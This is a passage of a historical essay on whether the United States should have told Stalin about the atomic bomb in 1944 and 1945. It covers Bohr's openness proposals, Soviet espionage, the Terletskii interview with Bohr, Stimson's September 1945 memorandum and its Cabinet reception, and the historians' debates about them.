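Stimson's reason for telling Stalin had little to do with Bohr's larger hopes. He expected to use the bomb within a few weeks of the Potsdam conference, and thought that staying silent and then suddenly using it might seriously damage frankness among the allies. He was also unsure how far frankness should go. In September, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he recalled asking at Potsdam whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state.

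The mood at the conference changed on 21 July, when Groves's full account of the Trinity test arrived. Truman told Stimson that it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence". The next day Churchill told Stimson that Truman had bossed the whole meeting. Churchill, who had rejected disclosure in 1944, was no longer worried about informing the Russians. According to Stimson's account in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, Churchill was now "rather inclined to use it as an argument in our favor in the negotiations".

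On 24 July Truman told Stalin about a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and said little else. He did not call it atomic, say that the Americans knew of Soviet work in the field, or propose talks about the future, and so left out almost everything that made Stimson's script an opening.

Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply, and Holloway compares three versions in the Nuclear Museum interview. Truman remembered Stalin hoping that the Americans would use the weapon against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, who was standing nearby, recalled only a word of thanks. Stalin's interpreter, who translated the exchange, wrote that Stalin only nodded, saying nothing.

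In their memoirs, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and the diplomats Vyacheslav Molotov and Andrei Gromyko all report that after Truman's remark at Potsdam, Stalin said in private that the Soviet project must go faster or that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace. They wrote with knowledge of Hiroshima and the Cold War, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Holloway guesses that the remark came as a political shock, although Stalin knew about the American project from his spies. But the Soviet general staff did not bring forward its attack on Japan until after Hiroshima.

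### What Sherwin, Rhodes and Holloway conclude

Sherwin's argument for openness is mainly a criticism of Western leaders. He argues that by rejecting Bohr's approach, Roosevelt left Truman a policy that already ruled it out. Rhodes treats the idea more broadly, presenting Bohr as having seen before anyone in power that the bomb was an opportunity as well as a danger, because no country could protect itself from it alone. Both claims could be true even if Stalin would not have signed any agreement.

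A passage reproduced on Stafforini's website, apparently by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, goes much further. It includes the claim that if politicians had accepted the Franck Report, "none of our subsequent terrors would have arisen". No document from 1944 or 1945 supports this claim that they could have stopped the arms race.

Holloway, who gave up Bohr's outlook while writing *Stalin and the Bomb*, thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. Bohr hoped above all that the powers would see the weapon as a threat to all of them, but Holloway finds it very hard to imagine Stalin thinking that way. He adds that Truman did not think that way either.

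Holloway wishes Truman had spoken plainly at Potsdam, much as the Interim Committee advised. Truman could have said that the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on the bomb, that the Americans meant to use it against Japan, and that the allies would have to discuss how to handle it after the war. Holloway thinks this might have prevented some of the damage the bomb did to relations between the two countries. But he is not certain, because Stalin might have heard it as a threat, a reminder that the Americans had something he lacked.

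### How well the premises hold up

Bohr was right that the bomb could not be kept secret. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, within the range that Bush and Conant had given. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb without its spies, though Holloway thinks it would have taken longer. In an unpublished paper of 1941, the physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for one. But building a bomb did not become as easy for other countries as Bohr had expected.

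Bohr's plan assumed that disclosure would give Stalin important news, but because of the leak, Stalin already knew about the project. An American announcement could only have shown him that Washington was willing to speak openly. That might have mattered a good deal to a man who suspected the opposite, but it was much less than Bohr had meant to offer.

The evidence that secrecy caused the race is weaker. Soviet work on the bomb began during the war, before any American announcement, and became a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. The bomb's success and destructiveness seem to have shocked Moscow in August 1945, and a frank talk in July would not have softened that shock. Franck's committee had the better argument, because it expected the first public display of the weapon to start the race. Burr reports Sherwin's observation that the committee and Truman's advisers both expected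 an attack on Japan to shock the Russians, but drew opposite conclusions from it. Even if Truman had held the bomb back, the Trinity test would have given Stalin a reason to build his own once he learned of it.

It is reasonable to think that secrecy made the race more hostile. Bohr had predicted that an approach left too late would look like coercion, and by June 1945 Truman and Stimson were planning to trade atomic partnership for concessions in Eastern Europe. The Soviet memoirs, though flawed, describe Stalin seeing American policy as the coercion Bohr had feared it would resemble. On 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, Stalin told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic programme. His willingness to volunteer this suggests that Truman might have been able to mention the Soviet programme at Potsdam without provoking a confrontation.

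The weakest premise is that early disclosure would have led Stalin to see the bomb as a common danger. Bohr wrote in March 1945 that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once the partners had had time to think about the consequences of refusing. The best test of this is how Roosevelt and Churchill, the first two leaders he approached, had responded. They were allies with similar governments and knew far more about the project than any first conversation would have told Stalin, yet they concluded that the bomb was an advantage to keep. There is little reason to expect that Stalin, told less and trusting less, would have been more generous. Bohr also asked for foreign supervision of all major Soviet industry and military work, which was harder for a police state to accept than for the democracies.

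In 1948 Bohr urged the American secretary of state to directly propose full mutual openness, and in his letter of 1950 he insisted that the opportunity still existed. By then he was asking for openness first, because years of talks at the United Nations had produced nothing and he thought openness might make agreement on atomic energy possible.

Telling Stalin about the bomb looked more likely to reduce hostility in 1944 than in 1945, because an early word might have passed for friendly advice, but in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. By July 1945 the Interim Committee, the leading physicists, Stimson and even Churchill all favoured saying something, and Truman needed to say only a little more than he did. The script Stimson had described allowed Truman to refuse all technical details, so the main risk was that Stalin would take candour as a boast. Stalin seems to have taken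 Truman's vaguer remark as a boast anyway.

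## What Soviet spies had already told Moscow

When Truman spoke to Stalin at Potsdam, Soviet intelligence had been reporting on the atomic bomb for almost four years. For most of the war, Moscow did very little with these reports. Whether telling Stalin about the bomb would have been pointless, and whether he had long since decided to build his own, depends on what the reports contained and how Moscow used them.

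### From the MAUD report to the copied bomb

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. The British government asked six physicists, the MAUD committee, to check the idea. In July 1941 they reported that about 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb might take two or three years. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that a copy of the report reached Moscow in October. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he thinks it almost certainly came from John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union.

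Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was closing in on the city, and a weapon three years away could not help. Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, also distrusted the Cambridge spies because their material seemed too good. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer who explained that Beria suspected the enemy of luring the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort" on a project with no future. Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* examines this case together with Stalin's unpreparedness for the German invasion that June.

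American secrecy was another warning to Moscow. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. It is unclear whether his letter alone would have changed anything, but more intelligence was arriving, including reports of German work. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

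Kurchatov first saw the intelligence that autumn. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had written the MAUD report. He later told the official overseeing the work that espionage had allowed him to "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. Since he could not reveal his source, he offered the stolen ideas as suggestions in seminars, and his colleagues investigated them. Many of them believed that some other Soviet group was working on the same questions.

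The most valuable reports came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. Plutonium made in a reactor contains an isotope whose nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons. If a bomb fires two pieces of plutonium together, as the Hiroshima bomb did with uranium, these neutrons start the chain reaction too early and the weapon fizzles. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium very quickly from all sides. Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to experiment with, learned of the problem from Fuchs. He also gave them the solution, with a sketch of the bomb and its main dimensions.

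Theodore Hall, an American physicist who approached Soviet intelligence at nineteen, also passed on information from Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, attributes both men's spying to a belief that the bomb should be shared, which he thinks was not far from Bohr's case against secrecy. There may have been other spies. A letter defending a Soviet spymaster's memoirs in The New York Review of Books cited a claim by Russian intelligence that it had never named ten of its major atomic agents.

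Agents even forecast the Trinity test, predicting that a plutonium device with a yield of 5 kilotons would go off on 10 July 1945. The test came six days later, and the yield was about four times as large. Stalin apparently received this forecast just before Potsdam. It is less clear whether he knew that the Americans planned to use the bomb against Japan. The Carnegie summary says that Fuchs had reported a plan to do so if the test succeeded, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of such a plan. If Holloway is right, Stalin knew a good deal about the weapon but much less about his allies' intentions.

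In October 1945 Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb for his scientists to duplicate, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Kurchatov and Khariton based the first Soviet bomb on Fuchs's description. Khariton told Holloway that they copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly, though the copy was probably not exact. In 1992 Russia's atomic ministry stopped a history journal from printing documents that included Fuchs's description, arguing that publication might breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

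### How much time espionage saved

According to the best estimates in Holloway's book, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from spies. The American monopoly would then have lasted six or seven years instead of four. This estimate is a counterfactual too, and it assumes that Stalin would have made the same enormous effort after Hiroshima.

Participants have their own reasons to exaggerate or play down how much espionage helped. Intelligence veterans said they had given the project a shortcut. Physicists wanted credit for their work, and Khariton and Smirnov's *The Khariton version* rejects the claim that spies rather than scientists were responsible for the bomb. Khariton accepted that the intelligence obtained in 1945 was good, but said that it "still required an enormous amount of work". In May 1994 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service conceded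 that espionage had "played only a subsidiary role". This concession deserves some weight because the service had good reason to claim a larger role.

The project also needed more than a design. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. That spring Khariton had helped find a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later the first plutonium production reactor had to shut down for a year. The enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If they had produced it sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium weapon of the simpler Hiroshima type, and the implosion design would have mattered less.

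### Terletskii's visit to Bohr

In the autumn of 1945 Beria also tried to get information from Bohr, who had returned to Copenhagen. The job went to Department S, a new intelligence section under Pavel Sudoplatov, who had spent most of his career in sabotage and assassination. Beria told Stalin that Bohr had been approached because he was well known for supporting the exchange of scientific achievements (Beria, 1945, *Beria’s Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*). The agents pretended to be looking for equipment that the Germans had taken from Soviet laboratories.

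Their physicist, Yakov Terletskii, had spent less than a week learning about nuclear technology. Wellerstein thinks Beria wanted a novice because an expert's questions might have shown Bohr how much Moscow knew. Terletskii brought a letter of introduction from Bohr's old friend Kapitza, who had written it at Beria's insistence. A Copenhagen professor sympathetic to Moscow asked Bohr to see Terletskii confidentially. Bohr refused to meet in secret and alerted Danish, British and American intelligence. His son Aage, also a physicist, sat in on both meetings, on 14 and 16 November.

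Terletskii asked Bohr 22 questions that Kurchatov and others had prepared. The Wilson Center's *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945) gives the Soviet record in English. The record is imperfect because Terletskii and his interpreter reconstructed the answers from memory, and the interpreter did not understand the physics. But readers can compare it with the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the Manhattan Project, published that August. Soviet translators had a Russian edition of the report ready by 10 November.

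Most of Bohr's answers contained only information already in the Smyth Report. He said that the Americans separated uranium-235 by diffusion and with mass spectrographs, and the report described both methods. Terletskii also asked how many neutrons each fission releases, which designers need to know to calculate how much material a bomb requires. Bohr said more than two and would not be more exact. The report had put the number between one and three. The American government kept the precise average, 2.5, secret until 1950, although physicists had published a figure of 2.3 before the war.

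Other answers were misleading. Terletskii's wording is hard to follow, but he seems to have asked whether the explosion compresses the bomb's material. Bohr replied that this was unnecessary. The plutonium bomb works by compression, and Bohr had settled an argument at Los Alamos over which neutron source to put inside it. He also said he did not know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of, which Wellerstein is fairly sure was a lie. Bohr dismissed the idea of a much stronger "super-bomb" made of some new substance as unreal. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the project's directors did not ignore reports of such a weapon, but Bohr's answer strengthened their view that the fission bomb should come first.

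*Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (1945) is only half a page long. In it, Kurchatov noted that Bohr's answer about uranium-235 had satisfied the colleague who wanted it, and he referred one theoretical remark to three physicists for study. Wellerstein suspects that Kurchatov made the trip to question Bohr sound useful in order to please Beria.

### Sudoplatov's version

In 1994 Sudoplatov, then in his late eighties, told a very different story in *Special Tasks*, a memoir written with his son and the American authors Jerrold and Leona Schecter. It said that in November 1945 the Soviet Union had built its first reactor but could not start it, and that Bohr identified the fault from a drawing. It also named Oppenheimer, Fermi and the physicist Leo Szilard as sources of atomic secrets.

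Yuri Smirnov, a physicist who had worked on Soviet nuclear weapons, replied in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project that there was no reactor for Bohr to repair. Kurchatov's group began preparing the building only in 1946, and the reactor started without trouble on 25 December that year. Beria's 16-page report to Stalin, which Sudoplatov was responsible for preparing, mentions no accident or faulty reactor. Sudoplatov would hardly have kept it from Stalin if Bohr had rescued the project.

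Sudoplatov's defenders pointed out that he had described the mission in a secret letter to the Soviet leadership in 1982, long before he had American co-authors. This makes it less likely that they invented the story. But the letter already included the accident that could not have happened, so he had probably misremembered or embellished the story by then.

The Copenhagen papers concern only Bohr. For the other three scientists, the main evidence is an FBI review of its counterespionage files. In May 1995 the bureau's director wrote that it had no credible evidence that any of the four had spied for a foreign power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Clears Top Physicists of Passing A-Bomb Secrets* (1995). The bureau's evidence included lists of Soviet agents and helpers that named none of the four. Nobody outside the government could check the lists, which were still classified. For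 Bohr, the Soviet documents are much stronger evidence than his absence from those lists.

### Was there any point in telling Stalin what he knew?

Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the atomic bomb project, which Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to disclose. But only the two governments could tell Stalin that they were willing to discuss the bomb with him.

Stalin's knowledge may have made British and American silence more damaging, because he could see during the war that the two countries were hiding their most important weapon from a partner who was doing much of the fighting. He also could not raise the subject without hinting at how he had found out. Holloway was struck by how long the silence lasted. Between Hiroshima and the start of United Nations negotiations in June 1946, Moscow and Washington arranged for a commission to discuss the bomb but held no talks on the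 substance.

Bohr's argument eventually reached Stalin through the secret police. When Terletskii asked whether there was any defence against atomic bombs, Bohr said that the only one was international control, and that no country could keep the discovery to itself. Beria sent this to Stalin along with Bohr's other answers. Smirnov calls this the mission's one real success. It had no visible effect on Stalin, who told Kurchatov in January 1946 to build the bomb "on a Russian scale". But this is a poor test of whether openness could have worked, because Bohr spoke for no government and could offer no concessions. At most, it suggests that the argument alone did not move Stalin.

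Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, because he feared the American monopoly more than the weapon, and the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb. The advocates of openness did not mention that an official announcement might also have helped the Soviet project. Beria had suspected for years that the spies' reports were bait. If Roosevelt had confirmed them in 1944, he would have removed that doubt, and the project might have sped up a year earlier than it did. The shortage of uranium and the demands of the war would have limited the acceleration, but an American president in 1944 could not have known by how much.

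### Had Stalin already decided?

Spying shows interest in a weapon, but it takes far fewer resources than building one. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. The German project, which came nowhere near a bomb, was about the same size, while the Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand. In a 1944 letter (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*), Kurchatov complained to Beria that the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" compared with the colossal work abroad. As late as May 1945, the two men asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff.

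By then Moscow had held the MAUD report for three and a half years and had been receiving Fuchs's material from Los Alamos for months. A leader determined to have the bomb whatever it took would surely have started looking for uranium. But the country was fighting for its survival until May 1945, the project was growing, and Soviet teams were searching Germany for uranium and scientists within days of the victory. The project's small scale may reflect poverty and doubt more than any willingness to do without the bomb.

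The evidence therefore does not show that Stalin was committed to an all-out race before Hiroshima, so an earlier approach might have met a less settled policy. But it is also a problem for Bohr's hope of a shared sense of danger. Soviet leaders had detailed reports, yet they do not seem to have grasped how much the bomb would matter until it destroyed a city, and by then they saw the danger as coming from the United States.

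### Could anyone have kept the secret?

The leaks support Bohr's premise that the secret would not keep, though not for the reason he gave. He expected other industrial countries to work out the bomb for themselves, as Zeldovich and Khariton had begun to do before any stolen report reached Soviet scientists. Their 1941 calculation drew on a paper that Peierls had published openly, which was also the basis for his own estimate with Frisch. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. Independent discovery was possible but not certain. German physicists never made the calculation properly, and Werner Heisenberg, their leading figure, was still unsure how much material a bomb needed when he heard about Hiroshima.

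A British diplomat reported that by November 1945 Bohr believed Moscow already knew every essential secret and that the only American advantage was in production. Bohr was closer to the truth than he could have known, since Beria had received the plan of the plutonium bomb in October.

The Soviet Union kept its own secrets much better. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after it tested its first bomb, a CIA memorandum gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. If both governments had opened their work to each other, as Bohr proposed, the Americans would have learned far more than the Russians, who already had much of what they wanted. Washington therefore had a better reason to propose openness than it realised, and Stalin had a reason to refuse.

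## The American choice in autumn 1945

The bombing of Hiroshima made the weapon public, and the question became what to offer Stalin. On 11 September 1945, shortly before he retired as secretary of war, Stimson urged Truman to approach Moscow directly and propose that both countries stop making atomic bombs. Bundy lists this among the missed chances.

### What Stimson would have offered

Stimson had changed his mind over the summer. At Potsdam on 21 July he gave Truman an unofficial paper advising him to go slowly on any disclosure until Russia had put constitutional liberties into practice. In the meantime, he thought, the government should look for ways to use its head start to bring that change about. By September he had decided that using the bomb to press for reform would not work. He thought the Russians would resent the demand so much that an agreement would become less likely, and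 that the world could not wait for the Soviet system to soften.

In his new memorandum, Stimson suggested that the United States, after talking to the British, might make Moscow an offer with three parts:

- The Americans would stop improving and manufacturing atomic bombs if the Russians and the British did the same.
- They would impound the bombs they already had if all three governments promised never to use one in war unless all of them agreed.
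- The three countries might share the later benefits of atomic energy for commercial and humanitarian purposes.

In return, Moscow had only to accept the same halt and the same limit on use. Stimson asked for nothing in Eastern Europe, although in June he and Truman had planned to seek concessions there in exchange for atomic partnership. His proposal also had large gaps. He did not mention inspection or explain who would guard the impounded bombs, and he wanted to make the approach only when "immediate political considerations" allowed, which left the timing open.

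The terms were also less equal than they looked. A halt would have left the Americans with working factories, a tested design and some finished bombs in storage, and the Russians with only a laboratory. Stalin could easily have seen it as a way of making the American lead permanent.

Stimson called the direct approach the most important point in his programme. He thought the Russians would not take seriously a scheme proposed by many small nations that had shown little power or responsibility in the war, and that loose debate at an international conference would discourage them. He believed an American proposal would carry more weight because the bomb was an American achievement. France and China could join later, followed by the United Nations. He also wanted the offer to reach Stalin before repeated threats, open or implied, had damaged the peace talks.

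Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith, but said a long life had taught him that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He also admitted that the Russians might get the bomb a little sooner as a result. But he expected them to get it anyway, in four to twenty years, and thought the exact date mattered much less than whether they were willing partners when it came.

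### The Cabinet meeting of 21 September

Truman put the subject to his Cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Stimson told his colleagues that the United States had no secret to give away, because the secret would come out anyway. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) is a terse official document, but it records the position of almost everyone present.

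| Position | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Agreed with Stimson | Dean Acheson (State), Robert Patterson (War), Lewis Schwellenbach (Labor), Philip Fleming, Paul McNutt, John Blandford |
| Leaned his way | Henry Wallace (Commerce), Robert Hannegan (Post Office), Abe Fortas (Interior) |
| Wanted a delay or more study | J. A. Krug, John Snyder, Senator Kenneth McKellar |
| Wanted to keep the secret | Fred Vinson (Treasury), Tom Clark (attorney general), Clinton Anderson (Agriculture) |
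| Reserved judgment | James Forrestal (Navy), Leo Crowley |

Vinson made the fullest case against Stimson. He asked whether the United States should give everything and receive nothing, and recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy and then fallen asleep until Japan attacked. If the country gave away the bomb, he said, it might as well forget about having adequate armed forces. Krug agreed with Stimson but wanted to wait six months for tempers to cool. Truman said that relations with Russia and Britain were improving and that a lasting peace required mutual trust.

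Most speakers in the Cabinet argued over whether to share "the secret", a question that Stimson's memorandum had hardly raised. Truman had to point out that he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. The minutes mention no discussion of halting production, impounding the bombs or giving three governments a say over their use.

Newspapers added to the confusion after someone leaked a version of the debate within a day or so. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a New York Times report that the Cabinet had considered a plan by Wallace to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. According to the report, opponents thought Britain and the United States would find an antidote before the Russians could develop the weapon. Forrestal also wrote in his diary that Wallace was wholeheartedly for giving the bomb to the Russians. In the official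 minutes, Wallace says only that science cannot be restrained and that the country must choose between bitterness and peace. The public therefore first heard of Stimson's idea as Wallace's plan to give the bomb away.

### What Acheson and Bush added

Truman asked the attendees for their views in writing. Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, endorsed the whole proposal. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he noted that Stimson had not suggested revealing how to build the weapon.

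Acheson was running the State Department while Secretary Byrnes was in London. His paper, which archivists summarise under the title *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman*, was more practical than Stimson's. Acheson thought other countries already knew the theory and no nation could protect itself once its rivals had the weapon. He also thought the Russians would see America's joint work with Britain and Canada as an alliance against them. He proposed exchanging scientific information gradually, working together on atomic power, and having each side renounce further weapons development under "adequate inspection". The first talks would disclose nothing of substance that was not already public. Truman would explain his reasons to Congress and later ask it for any laws an agreement required.

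Bush, who had wanted inspectors since 1944, also supported an approach to Moscow in a paper of 25 September. He proposed starting with an exchange of scientific knowledge and argued that this would not give away the bomb, because the real secrets lay in its construction and manufacturing processes. He saw the exchange partly as a way to test Soviet intentions while giving up little.

By the end of September, Truman had a version of the plan that addressed inspection, Congress and secrecy, which Stimson's paper had covered in little detail. But each addition that made the plan safer for Americans was also another condition Stalin would have to accept.

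### Byrnes in London

Byrnes had missed the Cabinet debate because he was in London at the Council of Foreign Ministers, which the wartime allies had set up to draft the peace treaties. The meeting opened on the day Stimson signed his memorandum. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Byrnes expected the American monopoly to make the Russians more manageable. Before leaving, he had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman raise international consultation with Congress.

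In the memorandum, Stimson warned against this kind of diplomacy. If the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion and the Soviet effort to get a bomb would both grow. Two days later, at a reception, Soviet foreign minister Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes replied that southerners carried their artillery in their hip pockets, and that he would pull the bomb out if Molotov did not stop stalling.

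Everyone laughed, but Molotov would not compromise. The ministers quarrelled over the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria and over who should help write the treaties, and the conference broke up on 2 October without an agreement. Holloway traces Stalin's policy of stubbornness to this meeting. Stalin adopted it because he feared that concessions would invite more pressure. Byrnes may have hoped the bomb would make the Russians more accommodating, but it seems to have made them less so.

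Byrnes made no threats with the bomb in the formal sessions, and he had no deal to offer in return for restraint. He hoped the bomb would influence the Russians without his having to discuss it. On 10 October he told Patterson and Forrestal that he had ordered the American delegate to the new United Nations to remove every reference to the bomb from a speech. He worried that Molotov would seize on any public mention of control and demand talks. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes insists that the allies first see "whether we can work out a decent peace". Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

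Byrnes had a better argument than this by 23 October, when he described a visit from Oppenheimer to the same two colleagues. Oppenheimer thought that someone should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes replied that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. American representatives could hardly move around Romania and Bulgaria, and conditions in Russia were much worse, so he asked how inspectors could work there. According to the State Department minutes, Oppenheimer "finally admitted that this situation was pretty bad". Patterson still defended Stimson's memorandum and said it included a right of visitation, which is not in the text. It seems that even the memorandum's supporters assumed a sensible offer must include inspection.

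### From Truman's message to the Moscow conference

On 3 October Truman sent Congress a message on atomic energy. He accepted Stimson's and Acheson's premise that the essential theory was already widely known, and he proposed talks on international control, as Time's *Heads Up* reported. But the talks were to begin with Britain and Canada and then move on to other nations.

Five days later, Truman told reporters in Tennessee that the United States would not share the engineering know-how behind the bomb, and that other countries would have to catch up on their own. This was consistent with what he had told the Cabinet about industrial knowledge, but it sounded like a refusal. TASS (1945), the Soviet news agency, included the remark in a secret digest of 12 October that is now among Stalin's papers. The digest also quoted a Washington newspaper's prediction that the Russians would see the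 remark as an attempt to pressure them and work even harder on their own bomb.

Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the British and Canadian prime ministers, came to Washington in November. Shortly before they arrived, Bush and Groves suggested a gesture that the United States could make alone. It would keep producing explosive material but store it in bars instead of assembling bombs, and later invite international inspectors to check. In their *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (1945), Bush and Groves pointed out that the only drawback would be the time needed to prepare the material for use. The idea was tentative, but it shows that even Groves, who had more faith in the American lead than almost anyone, could imagine limiting the country's readiness to use atomic weapons.

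In the *Agreed Declaration between the US, UK and Canada on Atomic Energy* (1945), signed on 15 November, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers said that only preventing war could give complete protection against the bomb. They called for a United Nations commission to work on the control of atomic energy. They were willing to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same, but would withhold industrial details until there were enforceable safeguards.

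This was nearly the reverse of Stimson's sequence. Some consultation with the British was unavoidable, since Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1943 that neither country would pass atomic information to a third party without the other's consent. Stimson had wanted to talk to the British too, but to get their backing for a private American offer to the Soviet Union. Instead, the Soviets learned from a joint declaration what the three Western partners had decided, and were invited into a large international body as one member among many.

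Byrnes then arranged for the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers to meet in Moscow in December. He brought a plan for control drafted by two of his officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, one of several from these months that Zaidi and Dafoe list. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The ministers agreed to sponsor the United Nations commission, and Molotov won a provision that it would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly established the commission in January 1946.

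Stalin did speak about the bomb at a dinner in Moscow. Molotov joked that Conant, who had come as an adviser, might have some atomic material in his pocket. Charles Bohlen, the American interpreter, recalled that Stalin rebuked Molotov, said the subject was too serious for jokes, and proposed a toast to the American scientists and to working together for peaceful ends. The toast may have been sincere, but it was a single gesture, and work on the Soviet bomb continued.

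The Moscow agreement settled where the governments would hold talks but postponed them, so the lack of talks that Holloway found striking in his Nuclear Museum interview lasted until June 1946. Whatever the flaws in Stimson's proposal, nobody presented it to Stalin.

### Herken's argument and Alperovitz's

In *The Winning Weapon*, Herken blames this mostly on faith in the monopoly. He argues that American leaders expected their lead to last a long time, partly because Groves told them that other countries lacked the industry and the uranium. They therefore thought they could wait for the Russians to accept American terms instead of bargaining. The bomb then failed to win concessions, and the Soviet test ended the monopoly after four years. By then the United States had used up the period in which it had most to offer. Turchetti also describes a policy of keeping atomic knowledge secret to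 build a monopoly.

Groves gave his superiors reasons for confidence. He told the Interim Committee that the Russians would need twenty years, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found very large deposits of uranium in their occupation zone in Germany.

Herken's explanation works less well for the rest of the government. Stimson and Patterson used a range of four to twenty years, and Patterson said in October that all the scientists agreed on five to fifteen. Even Groves, testifying in Congress that month, gave five to twenty. Few of them thought the monopoly would be permanent, but the range was wide enough for each reader to choose the end that suited him. A reader who chose four years could conclude that Truman had to hurry, while one who chose twenty could conclude that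 he had time to see how the peace treaties turned out. Some of the objections also did not depend on the length of the lead. Vinson worried about getting nothing in return and Byrnes about inspection, and both concerns would have been just as reasonable if everyone had known that the Russians would test a bomb in 1949.

Gar Alperovitz had made a stronger claim in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965). He argued that Truman and his advisers delayed their confrontation with Stalin until the bomb was ready, that they used it on Japan largely to make the Soviet Union give way in Eastern Europe, and that they had other means of ending the war. Herken's case does not depend on whether Alperovitz or Bernstein is right about the motive, because officials could have bombed Japan to end the war and still hoped afterwards, as Byrnes plainly did, that the bomb would help them with Stalin.

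Accepting Alperovitz's thesis would also weaken the case for a missed opportunity in 1945, which depends on the American government having been open to persuasion. Leaders who had just destroyed two cities to impress Moscow would hardly have agreed, a month later, to lock their remaining bombs away. In Herken's account, American leaders misjudged how long their advantage would last, and better advice might have corrected them.

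### Truman's own views

In his recent book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman hated the bomb and spent much of his presidency trying to make sure that nobody used it again. On 10 August 1945, Truman told his Cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In his notes for a speech that December, reproduced on Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, he called the bomb a force for "wholesale slaughter".

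According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review, Wellerstein finds that in these months Truman did not think an arms race or a Cold War was inevitable, and did not assume that secrecy would keep the Russians from getting the bomb. This fits Truman's remarks to the Cabinet on 21 September, and it counts against any version of Herken's argument in which Truman himself believed the monopoly would last. Wellerstein also doubts that Truman made much of a decision about Hiroshima at all, which counts against Alperovitz.

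One possible reason Truman did not make the offer is a habit that Lauder describes in another review, *The Burden of the Bomb*. Truman tended to make small decisions that kept his options open while bureaucratic momentum and politics carried policy somewhere he had not meant it to go. Autumn 1945 looks like an example. Truman never rejected Stimson's memorandum. He asked for more papers, sent Congress a message that took something from both sides, talked to the British first because they were asking to talk, and left the Russians to Byrnes, the member of his government least inclined to approach them. He was also not following the details closely. According to the Truman Library minutes, he admitted at one Cabinet meeting that he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had.

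### Congress

Even a more decisive president would have faced a hostile Congress. When Patterson and Groves testified in October for a bill to create an atomic energy commission, one congressman complained that it would let the president barter the secret away, and another demanded an amendment forbidding him to pass information abroad. A senator who had introduced the bill favored the death penalty for betraying an atomic secret. TASS reported all this to Moscow, so Soviet leaders could see how little Truman might be able to deliver.

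In December, Arthur Vandenberg, the most influential Republican on foreign policy, led a group of leading senators to Truman to protest what Byrnes meant to propose in Moscow. They feared that Byrnes would agree to exchange information before any safeguards were in place. Truman had Acheson cable Byrnes about their concerns.

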